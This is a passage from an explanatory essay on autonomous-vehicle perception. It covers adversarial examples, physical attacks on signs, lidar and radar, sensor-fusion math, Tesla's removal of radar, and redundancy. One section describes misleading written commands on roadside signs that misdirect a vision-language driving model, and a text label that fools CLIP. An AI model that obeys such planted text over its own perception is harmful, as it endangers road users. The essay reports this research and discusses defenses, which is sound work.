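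Each tenfold increase in data lowered the share of successful attacks by an average of 3.2 percentage points. At that rate, going from a billion images to a trillion would lower it by less than 10 points. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. The most robust model, trained on a carefully selected collection, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images. Six people labeled masked pictures with over 93% accuracy even with the heaviest masks, while the accuracy of several of the models fell sharply with the lightest. Training a network on masked pictures protected it against masks of other shapes but not against masks of other colors.

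Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They studied the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by adjusting random noise until the network's confidence passed 90%, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied.

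The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one category vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs in a category vary in only 10 to 20. Most images sampled from the network's set look like pure noise to people. The number of images in a region tends to grow exponentially with its dimensions, hence the "exponential misalignment" in the paper's title. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every other image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network label it a cat.

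The theory predicts that more robust networks have smaller sets, and this held across 18 networks. The sets of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, but in a few of these networks' categories the samples began to look recognizably like horses, dogs and deer.

This is good evidence that the two properties go together, although it doesn't prove that one causes the other. The comparison with people is less secure because Salvatore and colleagues measured only the set of cat photographs. People can also recognize a cat in a drawing, or through a good deal of noise, so the set of images they would accept as cats must be larger.

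If adversarial examples come from a mismatch with human vision, more human-like networks should be more robust to them. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) checked this in 118 models, using 106 tests that include comparisons with brain recordings and human behavior. A model's average match with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Its match with human behavior explained about 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those of how a model uses texture and shape. General similarity to humans is therefore a poor predictor of robustness, though particular human traits may be useful.

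Adversarial robustness doesn't reliably make networks categorize images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which network's label was right. The four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer among other participants matched at least 85% of the time.

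The overall average score has to be 50%, because exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given answer. The near-chance scores therefore show only that none of the four networks was noticeably more human-like than its rivals. The results for 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people.

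An attacker can also make a picture unrecognizable while leaving the network's answer unchanged. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures until an independent network recognized only 48.5% of them, but the network under attack still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human recognition and the network's. Detectors that rely on a network's confidence caught none of these images. Because the images were made deliberately, they aren't evidence about ordinary bad weather such as fog, but they do show that high confidence doesn't guarantee that a camera is still delivering a usable picture.

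### Signs, infrared light and written commands

An attacker at the roadside has to alter a physical object, because they can't adjust individual pixels inside a car's computer. The alteration must still work after it is printed and then filmed from a distance, in varying light, by a moving camera. But it can be large and visible, as long as passersby take it for graffiti or dirt.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful use of altered signs against a commercial sign reader, which they fooled consistently in real driving. But a broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that most attacks failed. It tested four car models from leading brands against published methods of hiding stop signs and speed limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations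 of car, sign and method, though an attack that did work could work every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic software.

One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed every time the car looks. An attack that succeeds in 90% of independent looks would succeed in all of 20 looks only 12% of the time. Memory also makes a fake sign more effective, because the fake has to work just once. A fake that succeeds in 10% of independent looks would register at least once in 20 looks about 88% of the time. In practice looks aren't independent, so both figures exaggerate the effect of memory.

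These were driver-assistance features, and the attackers didn't know how they worked internally. Someone with a stolen copy of the software could probably do better. A robotaxi's detailed map, on the other hand, may already show where the stop signs are.

Other attacks exploit differences between cameras and eyes. Sato and colleagues (2024) reflected infrared laser light off traffic signs. People could not see the light, but cameras without an infrared filter recorded it. Sign-reading software made mistakes in at least 80.5% of outdoor tests from a moving vehicle. A detector that looked for physical traces of the reflections caught 96% of the attacks. An infrared filter over the lens would block most of the laser light but somewhat reduce the camera's sensitivity at night.

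This complicates the second premise, that cameras capture at least what eyes capture. Where a camera captures more than eyes do, an attacker can deceive it without drivers or pedestrians noticing. A camera that matched the human eye more closely would be safer in this one respect.

Vision-language models can read, so written text can mislead them in ways it couldn't mislead older driving networks. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP identified it as an iPod. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) misdirected a vision-language driving model in about four out of five trials by putting misleading written commands on signs in the scene. They also misdirected a small robotic car with printed signs.

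People also read everything on the road, but they know that a homemade sign doesn't override a red light. A driving model can't simply ignore text, since "road closed" and "detour" are legitimate instructions, so it has to determine who put up the sign and whether the rest of the scene fits. Until models can do that reliably, a sensible defense is to prevent the language model from overriding the parts of the system that detect obstacles and obey signals.

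### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at about 40 mph toward a wall printed with a picture of the road behind it. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, and went through the wall. A car with lidar made by Luminar stopped. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and in heavy water spray, while the lidar car stopped both times.

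Critics objected that Rober should have used the more advanced Full Self-Driving, that a lidar company had supplied the comparison car, and that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact. The last objection matters little because by the time Autopilot switched off, it was too late to stop. Even with firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, the car would need about 23 meters to stop from 40 mph, and at that speed it covers 23 meters in 1.3 seconds.

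The objection about the software is stronger. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Hardware 3 didn't detect the wall, and the driver had to brake. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and newer software stopped by itself. The car, the cameras and the software all differed, so we can't tell which made the difference, but the result shows that a camera-only car can pass the test.

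Video from a moving car should in principle be enough to detect a wall painted to look like a road, because a painted road doesn't move in the image like a real one. At 40 mph, everything on a wall 50 meters ahead grows in the image by about 36% per second, while real scenery 250 meters away grows by only 7%. A network that misses the wall is therefore failing to use information in the video. A driver with good stereo vision can also use the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight, which is about 215 arcseconds larger at 50 meters than at 250. That is more than ten times the smallest difference such a driver can detect.

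Drivers are unlikely to encounter a painted wall, but the test is useful as an extreme case of an object that blends into its background, like a pale truck against a bright sky. Lidar detected the wall easily because it measured the distance without having to recognize anything. But a mirror can deceive lidar by reflecting its pulses in another direction, so the lidar may report empty space or an object in the wrong place.

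### More sensors to deceive

Researchers have also deceived lidar and radar. A laser can send a lidar false echoes, which may create false objects or hide real ones. Sato and other colleagues (2024) tried this on nine lidars. Some newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder to create false objects, but a cruder attack could still hide real ones. In the same year, Hunt and colleagues at Duke University demonstrated MadRadar, a system that could make a car's radar detect a nonexistent vehicle, miss a real one or put it in the wrong place. It worked without advance knowledge of the radar's settings.

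A single object can also defeat two sensors at once. Cao and colleagues (2021) designed and 3D-printed objects, such as a misshapen traffic cone, that software combining camera and lidar data failed to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several kinds of object, and in simulation it made a vehicle controlled by an industry-grade driving system crash in every run. The attack deliberately caused a common-cause failure, because the object's shape distorted both the lidar reading and the camera image.

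So each new sensor gives an attacker another target. Whether it also gives the car a useful check depends on how the car combines the readings. Let $R^*_{\text{adv}}(S)$ be the lowest error that any rule using the sensors $S$ could guarantee against a given attacker. Adding a sensor $T$ can't raise this minimum either, because attacks on $T$ don't affect a rule that ignores it:

$$R^*_{\text{adv}}(S,T) \le R^*_{\text{adv}}(S)$$

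This holds even if the attacker completely controls $T$, so again, an extra sensor can do harm only through the software that uses it.

Suppose an attacker always attacks both the camera and the lidar, and each attack independently succeeds 10% of the time.

| The car brakes if | Success at hiding a real obstacle | Success at creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| the camera detects something | 10% | 10% |
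| either sensor detects something | 1% | 19% |
| both sensors detect something | 19% | 1% |

The second rule makes hitting a hidden obstacle ten times less likely but nearly doubles the number of needless stops. That is usually a good trade, although sudden braking on a highway is also dangerous, and a prankster might cause it deliberately. The benefit shrinks if the outcomes aren't independent. If half of the attacks that fool the camera also fool the lidar, hiding an obstacle succeeds 5% of the time instead of 1%.

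Many driving networks use neither rule. They learn from examples how much weight to give each sensor, and ordinary training doesn't force them to treat a disagreement between sensors as suspicious. Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked only the camera input of networks that combined cameras with lidar, and cut one standard detection score from 0.824 to 0.353. The lidar data was intact, but the networks depended too heavily on the images to benefit from it. Engineers can train a network with one sensor's data corrupted, or add a separate check that slows the car when lidar detects a solid object where the camera shows open road.

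With such a check, the added protection seems worth the added attack surface. The easiest attacks, such as a sticker, a poster or a misleading sign, affect only the camera. Fooling lidar or radar as well takes special equipment aimed at the car, or a carefully designed object in its path. An attacker willing to do that has simpler options, such as stealing a stop sign, which would mislead human drivers too.

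## Combining cameras with lidar and radar

A car with more sensors can drive worse even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The extra readings can't raise the lowest achievable error, but they can widen the processing gap. Engineers tune or train the software on a limited set of drives, and if the new sensor worked well on those, the software will keep relying on it when the sensor fails. The software also has to align the new sensor's readings with those from the other sensors and process everything in time, and it can do either badly.

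### From separate readings to one estimate

In the older kind of sensor fusion, each sensor has its own software, which produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The fusion software then merges the lists.

The software first aligns the readings in time. If the car is approaching a stopped truck at 30 meters per second and the camera frame is 50 milliseconds older than the radar reading, the truck is 1.5 meters farther away in the camera frame. The software corrects for this by using the estimated speed to update the older position.

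Next, it converts all positions to one coordinate system, using each sensor's mounting location and angle on the car. If a recorded angle is wrong by half a degree, the calculated position of an object 100 meters away shifts sideways by about 0.9 meters, a quarter of a lane.

The software then decides which detections belong to the same object. Suppose that two sensors measure distances $x_1$ and $x_2$, with typical errors (standard deviations) of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A common test compares the disagreement with what those errors would produce:

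$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

If $z$ is below a limit such as 3, the software treats the two detections as one object.

Finally, it averages the matched readings. If the errors are independent and average zero, the average $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$ has variance $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$. This is smallest when each reading's weight is proportional to one over its variance, which gives

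$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Say a camera measures the distance to a car as 60 meters, give or take 6, and a radar measures it as 50 meters, give or take 1. Then

$$\hat{x} = \frac{60/36 + 50/1}{1/36 + 1/1} \approx 50.3, \qquad \hat{\sigma} \approx 0.99$$

The combined estimate is about 50.3 meters, give or take 1 meter. The camera contributes little here because the radar is much better at measuring distance. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking objects, repeats this calculation with every new reading and treats its own prediction from the previous moment as one more measurement.

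### An echo from a bridge

Suppose that the camera detected a car about 60 meters ahead, but the radar echo came from a bridge over the road. The estimate of 50.3 meters is then off by almost ten times its stated error. $\hat{\sigma}$ doesn't reflect the mistake, because it depends only on the sensors' usual errors, not on how far apart their readings are. The matching test doesn't detect it either, since $z = 10/\sqrt{37}$, or about 1.6.

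Combining the speeds makes the problem worse. If the two cars are traveling at the same speed, the camera might measure the closing speed as 0 meters per second, give or take 3. The radar measures the bridge approaching at 30, give or take 0.1. The weighted average is almost exactly 30, so the software calculates that a collision is 1.7 seconds away and brakes hard on an open road, which drivers call phantom braking.

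Comparing the speeds before merging would prevent this, since they differ by ten times the expected amount. Measuring height would also help. InsideEVs attributes radar's false readings at overpasses and manhole covers to poor vertical resolution. From 50 meters away, the underside of a bridge 5 meters above the road is about 5 degrees above a radar in the car's grille. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed.

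The software can also allow for a wrong match. Suppose the radar echo belongs to something else 10% of the time, and such stray echoes are equally likely at any distance up to 160 meters. From the two distances alone, Bayes' rule gives a 4% chance that the 50-meter echo is a stray. A more accurate camera would make stray echoes easier to catch. If its typical error were 2 meters instead of 6, the same disagreement would raise the chance of a stray to 99%.

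### Merging features in an overhead map

Newer systems merge the sensors' data before deciding what objects are present. BEVFusion, a well-known research design from 2022, does this in a map of the surroundings as seen from above, or bird's-eye view. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe the steps:

1. One network turns each patch of the camera images into features, which are numbers that describe what the patch contains.
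2. The network estimates how likely the contents of each patch are to be at various distances, and spreads the features along the line of sight accordingly.
3. Another network divides the space around the car into small boxes and computes features from the lidar points in each.
4. The system adds up each set of features vertically, which produces two overhead maps.
5. A further network combines the maps. It looks at neighboring cells together, so it can correct small misalignments.
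6. The last layers use the combined map to estimate each object's position, size, direction and speed.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labeled drives, so nobody has to set them by hand. A faint shape in the image and a few lidar points in the same cell can also produce a detection together when neither would be enough alone. But the weights are fitted to the conditions in the training data, so they can be wrong when conditions change.

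### Sensor contention

Musk made his best-known argument against extra sensors in an August 2025 post, which Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reproduces: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called this problem sensor contention and said that it increased risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to improve safety. He also said it was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but in November Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some customers, in cars with five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras (News Controller's *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025)).

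The question is reasonable, as the bridge example shows, but it also arises with cameras alone, because cameras with overlapping views can disagree. 42HOW (2021), a Chinese trade publication, reports that five of a Tesla's eight cameras might capture a passing truck's trailer, and that merging their separate detections proved extremely difficult. Tesla solved this by feeding all eight cameras into one network that builds an overhead map. BEVFusion combines cameras with lidar in much the same way.

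Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, made the fullest case for removing radar in a June 2021 talk, three weeks after Tesla began shipping cars without it. He said vision was becoming perhaps 100 times better than radar, so radar was "holding it back" and adding noise (CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*).

He compared the new camera-only software with Tesla's older software, which used both cameras and radar. A viewer's notes, *Tesla Vision*, list his examples. When a car ahead braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost track of it and found it again. The older software also slowed for a bridge, and it detected a stationary truck only at 110 meters, while the new software first reacted at 180. At 75 mph, stopping within 110 meters requires hard braking, at 5.1 m/s², while stopping within 180 meters requires 3.1 m/s². According to the forum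 thread *Elon tweets "pure vision" will solve phantom braking*, which discusses the slide, the new software detected the truck steadily from about 145 meters, still well before the older software did.

McLellan (2021) warned in *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers* that Karpathy might have picked favorable examples. But according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Karpathy also reported that the new software had higher precision and recall, meaning fewer false detections and fewer misses.

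Even so, these results don't establish that radar was the problem, because Tesla changed the vision network and removed the radar at the same time. Separating the two effects would require testing the new network with and without radar. Karpathy, as quoted in the thread, acknowledged that Tesla could have tuned the radar software, but he thought this was "not really barking up the right tree." His argument was partly about where engineers should spend their time.

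A sensor that is much less accurate than another could do real damage only if the software gave it too much weight. If radar's typical error were 100 times the camera's, its variance would be 10,000 times as large, and radar would get about one ten-thousandth of the total weight under the formula.

A sensor's value depends on the decisions it improves, so bits per second, which Musk has also used to judge sensors, can be a misleading measure. Cameras deliver far more bits per second than radar or lidar, but millions of dark pixels may not improve any decision.

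Tesla kept using radar to prepare training data. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how Tesla used large networks, radar data and human reviewers to label a million 10-second videos. Offline, the software could use later parts of a video to correct errors in earlier parts, so Karpathy said it could fuse the sensors "calmly." Disagreement between camera and radar was one of more than 200 triggers that engineers used to find errors. Using disagreements this way is a good answer to Musk's question, since they can reveal an error even if they don't show which sensor is right.

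Musk's position was more qualified in 2021 than in his later post. That May, he wrote to Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision," but that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radars did exist and have since become common, including on Waymo's cars. His objection was therefore to the radar Tesla had, and it applies much less to current radar.

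### What an extra sensor costs

Karpathy made a different argument in 2022, after leaving Tesla. According to 4brad's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, he said that every sensor creates work well beyond buying it. The company has to find suppliers, calibrate the sensor, maintain its software, and adapt that software whenever a part changes. The sensor also adds to the code and to the systems that collect and process data. He thought that since driving needs vision anyway, and vision should eventually be enough, it was better to concentrate on vision and on building a large fleet.

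Limited engineering time is the strongest reason to leave sensors out, because it applies even if radar and lidar are useful. If a company's engineers spend a year on radar, they may shrink the processing gap less than they would have by improving the vision network. Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, agreed that more sensors bring more work and noise, but he thought that good sensor fusion could manage both and that the benefits were worth it.

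Hardware prices matter more to a carmaker than to a robotaxi company. Brad Templeton estimates in his 4brad article that each part adds two to five times its cost to a car's list price. At that rate, a \$200 lidar would add \$400 to \$1,000. For a robotaxi that covers 250,000 miles in its life, \$10,000 of extra sensors would cost only 4 cents per mile.

Lidar has also become much cheaper. In 2021, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University called cameras "dirt cheap compared to lidar" (IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*). By August 2026, lidar was standard on most Chinese electric cars, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Lower prices weaken the objection to lidar's cost, but they do little to reduce the engineering work that Karpathy described.

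### After Tesla removed radar

The first Teslas without radar had fewer features than the cars they replaced. Tesla temporarily limited Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and disabled Smart Summon and emergency lane departure avoidance. NHTSA withdrew its check marks for automatic emergency braking and three other safety features on these cars, but later restored them. In late 2022, Templeton wrote that Autopilot still couldn't go as fast as it had with radar.

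Complaints about phantom braking rose, although Musk had predicted that relying on vision alone would solve the problem. NHTSA received at least 107 complaints from November 2021 to January 2022, compared with 34 in the preceding 22 months, according to a Washington Post count cited in techyes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*. That is an increase from about 1.5 a month to 36.

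The agency opened an investigation in February 2022, when it had 354 complaints about 2021–2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022)). By May it had 758, according to its letter requesting information from Tesla. It closed the case on June 29, 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents reported by Tesla among 695,000 cars, but no crashes or injuries.

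The complaints don't establish that removing radar was the cause, though the timing makes it an obvious possibility. In fall 2021, Tesla also released a version of its Full Self-Driving software that it had to withdraw because of false collision warnings and unexpected braking. News coverage may then have prompted more owners to complain. The 2021 model year also includes cars that Tesla built with radar.

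Radar had also caused false braking. 42HOW blames it for much of the phantom braking in earlier Teslas, and Karpathy's bridge is an example. With the newer software, the triggers may have changed from bridges to other things. Tesla later turned off the radar in cars that already had it, so its records should allow a before-and-after comparison of the same vehicles. That would be better evidence than complaints if Tesla separated the radar's effect from that of other software changes.

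Some critics attribute Tesla's removal of radar to the 2021 chip shortage, which forced two Chinese carmakers to deliver cars before installing their radar. 42HOW finds this less convincing than Karpathy's account, because Tesla had begun rewriting its vision software more than a year earlier. Both explanations could be true, since the shortage could have sped up a change Tesla already wanted.

### Fusion with damaged sensors

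Researchers can measure sensor contention by damaging one sensor's data and checking whether the combined system does worse than it would without that sensor. Kumar and colleagues did much of this with BEVFusion. Without retraining the network, they blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns from real dirty lenses, and separately deleted lidar points at random. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a system finds objects in the right places without false detections.

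| Sensors in use | No damage | Camera images blurred | 90% of lidar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.6 | 20.9 | |
| Lidar | 64.7 | | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The combined system still scored slightly higher than lidar alone when the images were blurred, and well above either the intact camera or the damaged lidar when most of the lidar points were missing. Even a badly damaged second sensor helped in this test. The low camera score exaggerates the difference between the sensors, because BEVFusion's camera version uses single frames and newer camera-only detectors that use video do much better. Deleting lidar points at random also only roughly imitates real fog, which removes distant points more than near ones and adds false echoes.

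In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used recordings from real bad weather and got a different result. They added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar with 4D radar, and retrained the whole system. They also developed a method, RAF, that reduces the influence of unreliable parts of the image. The scores are for locating cars on an overhead map.

| Detector | Camera images | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added with RAF |
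|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| L4DR | partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR | fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | clear | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF | partly obscured | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF | fully obscured | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Adding the camera improved both detectors when its images were clear and made both worse, by up to 13.4 points, when snow, rain or fog obscured them. A fully obscured image contains no useful information, so the whole loss comes from how the detectors process it. Musk is therefore right that an extra sensor can make a system worse, although the harmful sensor in this case was the camera.

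Adding the camera also slowed the detectors down. 3D-LRF dropped from 9.75 to 6.95 frames per second, which adds about 41 milliseconds per frame. A car at 65 mph travels 1.2 meters in that time.

A third set of results comes from a benchmark that adds simulated weather to ordinary driving data. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, report mean average precision for models that trained on the original data:

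| Model | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | camera | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| CMT | both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

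The fusion models nearly always beat the lidar model, CenterPoint, even in bad weather. The exception is FUTR3D, which scored 3.2 points lower than CenterPoint in snow, although it scored 4.9 points higher in clear conditions. The models have different designs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding a camera. Simulated strong sun had no effect on DETR3D's score, which suggests that the simulated glare was much milder than glare that blinds a real camera.

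### Learning when to rely on each sensor

One remedy is to remove or damage a sensor's data at random during training. If the camera image is blank in some training examples, the network can reduce its errors on them only by learning to detect objects from lidar alone. CMT, which was trained this way, scored 61.4 in fog, while four fusion models that Zhao and colleagues list beside it scored between 53.2 and 54.8. But in rain it did worse than three of the four, so the method doesn't protect equally well against every kind of damage.

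Another is to estimate how reliable each reading is, which means letting $\sigma$ in the weighting formula change with conditions. If fog raises the camera's typical error from 6 meters to 30, the camera's weight relative to the radar's should fall by a factor of 25.

Park and colleagues apply this idea to each part of the image. Their system first learns to compare camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place, using images labeled as clear or fully obscured. The degree of match then serves as a training label for a small network that estimates reliability from the image alone. On the road, the system multiplies each image feature by

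$$0.2 + 0.8R$$

where $R$ is the estimated reliability, from 0 to 1. A feature from a clear part of the image keeps its full strength, while one from a snow-covered part keeps only a fifth.

L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4 when the network had to learn reliability only from its detection errors, but rose to 80.2 with the labels. Searching a small area around each expected match during training raised the score further, to 82.0, by making the system more tolerant of calibration errors. RAF estimates only the camera's reliability, so it doesn't protect against bad lidar or radar data.

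SARFusion has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch. For each possible object, a small network selects one branch based on the overall conditions and the data around the object. It might select the camera branch for a distant pedestrian with few lidar points and the lidar branch for a nearby car in glare. Adding the branches without a way to choose between them cut the score in clear conditions from 70.7 to 52.4. With the full selection method, the score was 71.1. Zhao and colleagues also degraded or removed sensor data when training the selection network, which may account for part of SARFusion's advantage in bad weather.

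Neither remedy would necessarily prevent phantom braking at a bridge. The radar measures the bridge's distance and speed correctly, so a network that looks for damaged data has nothing to detect. The error comes from assigning the bridge's echo to the car ahead, and the software has to catch it by comparing height, speed and position before merging the readings.

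## Redundancy and failures that channels share

A carmaker can avoid some problems of fusion by keeping the sensors in separate channels, each using its own software to determine whether the road ahead is clear. The advantage is that the probabilities of missing a hazard multiply if the channels' misses are independent. A camera channel and a radar-lidar channel that each miss one hazard in 10,000 would then both miss the same hazard only once in 100 million.

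Real channels share some causes of failure. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, treats a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures as common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw disables both channels. The rest are independent. If each channel misses a hazard with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $\beta$ at 5%, the first term is 1 in 200,000 and the second is about 1 in 110 million, so almost all joint misses come from the shared 5%. The second channel makes missed hazards 20 times rarer, which is worth having, but independence would have made them 10,000 times rarer. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut joint misses a hundredfold if the channels were independent, but only tenfold if $\beta$ stayed at 5%.

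Suppose each channel also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks of an empty road. As with attacks on two sensors, braking when either channel reports a hazard roughly doubles the false alarms, to about two in 10,000, and braking only when both do roughly doubles the misses.

| The car brakes if a hazard is reported by | Misses, if independent | Misses, if 5% are shared | False alarms, if independent |
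|---|---|---|---|
| its only channel | 1 in 10,000 | | 1 in 10,000 |
| either of two channels | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| both of two channels | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 100 million |
| at least two of three channels | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 33 million |

Voting among three channels reduces both kinds of error, but the third channel can't prevent misses from a shared cause that disables all three.

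### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Duplicate hardware protects well against wear because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write their own versions of a program, then running the versions together and taking a majority vote of their outputs. They assumed the versions would fail independently.

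Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran the programs on a million random test cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

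Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and programmers from different universities still shared faults.

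Redundancy still helped a lot. According to the paper's counts, an average program failed about 700 times, while a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. That is 36 times as often as independence predicts, but only 1/54 as often as a single program failed. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 2%. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and they didn't conclude that the method was useless. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea has attracted new interest because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. But versions written by one model, or by models that learned from similar code, may well share mistakes too.

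Channels can also fail together without sharing a fault, simply because some situations are hard for both. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the chances that channels A and B fail in a given situation, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their averages over all situations. If the channels fail independently within each situation, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

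The covariance is positive when the two channels tend to fail in the same situations. For example, if each channel misses one hazard in 100 in fog and none elsewhere, and 1% of hazards occur in fog, each misses one in 10,000 overall. But together they miss one in a million, which is 100 times the product of their individual miss rates. If one channel tends to do well where the other does poorly, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer hazards than it would if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to combine sensors with different weaknesses, such as cameras and radar.

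### One network behind many sensors

Eight cameras feeding one network are redundant against some failures. If a stone cracks one lens, a neighboring camera may still cover part of its view. But darkness and fog affect all eight at once, and all eight depend on the same network. If that network has never learned to recognize a person lying in the road, a second camera with a similar view will probably not help.

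Adding lidar to the same network removes some shared causes of failure, such as darkness. But both sensors still depend on the same network, training data and labels, and usually on the same computer. The network may also have learned to rely so heavily on one sensor that it fails without it. Jack Weast of Intel argued on these grounds that a single fused channel is "insufficient and unsafe" (Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*). That is too strong as a general rule, because BEVFusion still worked fairly well when Kumar and colleagues damaged one of its inputs. A fused network can tolerate a broken sensor if it has learned to, but a second sensor doesn't protect against errors in the network itself.

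A second network might provide that protection. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...?*, trained networks with different designs, training data and starting weights to classify small images. Even the most diverse networks' errors had a correlation of nearly 0.6. When two networks have the same error rate, this correlation equals their error consistency. If each network missed one hazard in 10,000 and the correlation were 0.6, both would miss the same hazard about once in 17,000, so adding the second network would cut misses by less than half.

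Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, though not to zero. Special training could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. These were toy problems on which errors are common, and the correlation among very rare errors could be quite different. Still, the results suggest that a different sensor adds more independence than a second network given the same image.

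### Aircraft accidents

MCAS, a software safety function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. The airplane had two vanes that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018, a vane on a Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the airplane crashed, killing 189 people. In their 2019 report, Indonesia's investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among the causes. A second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

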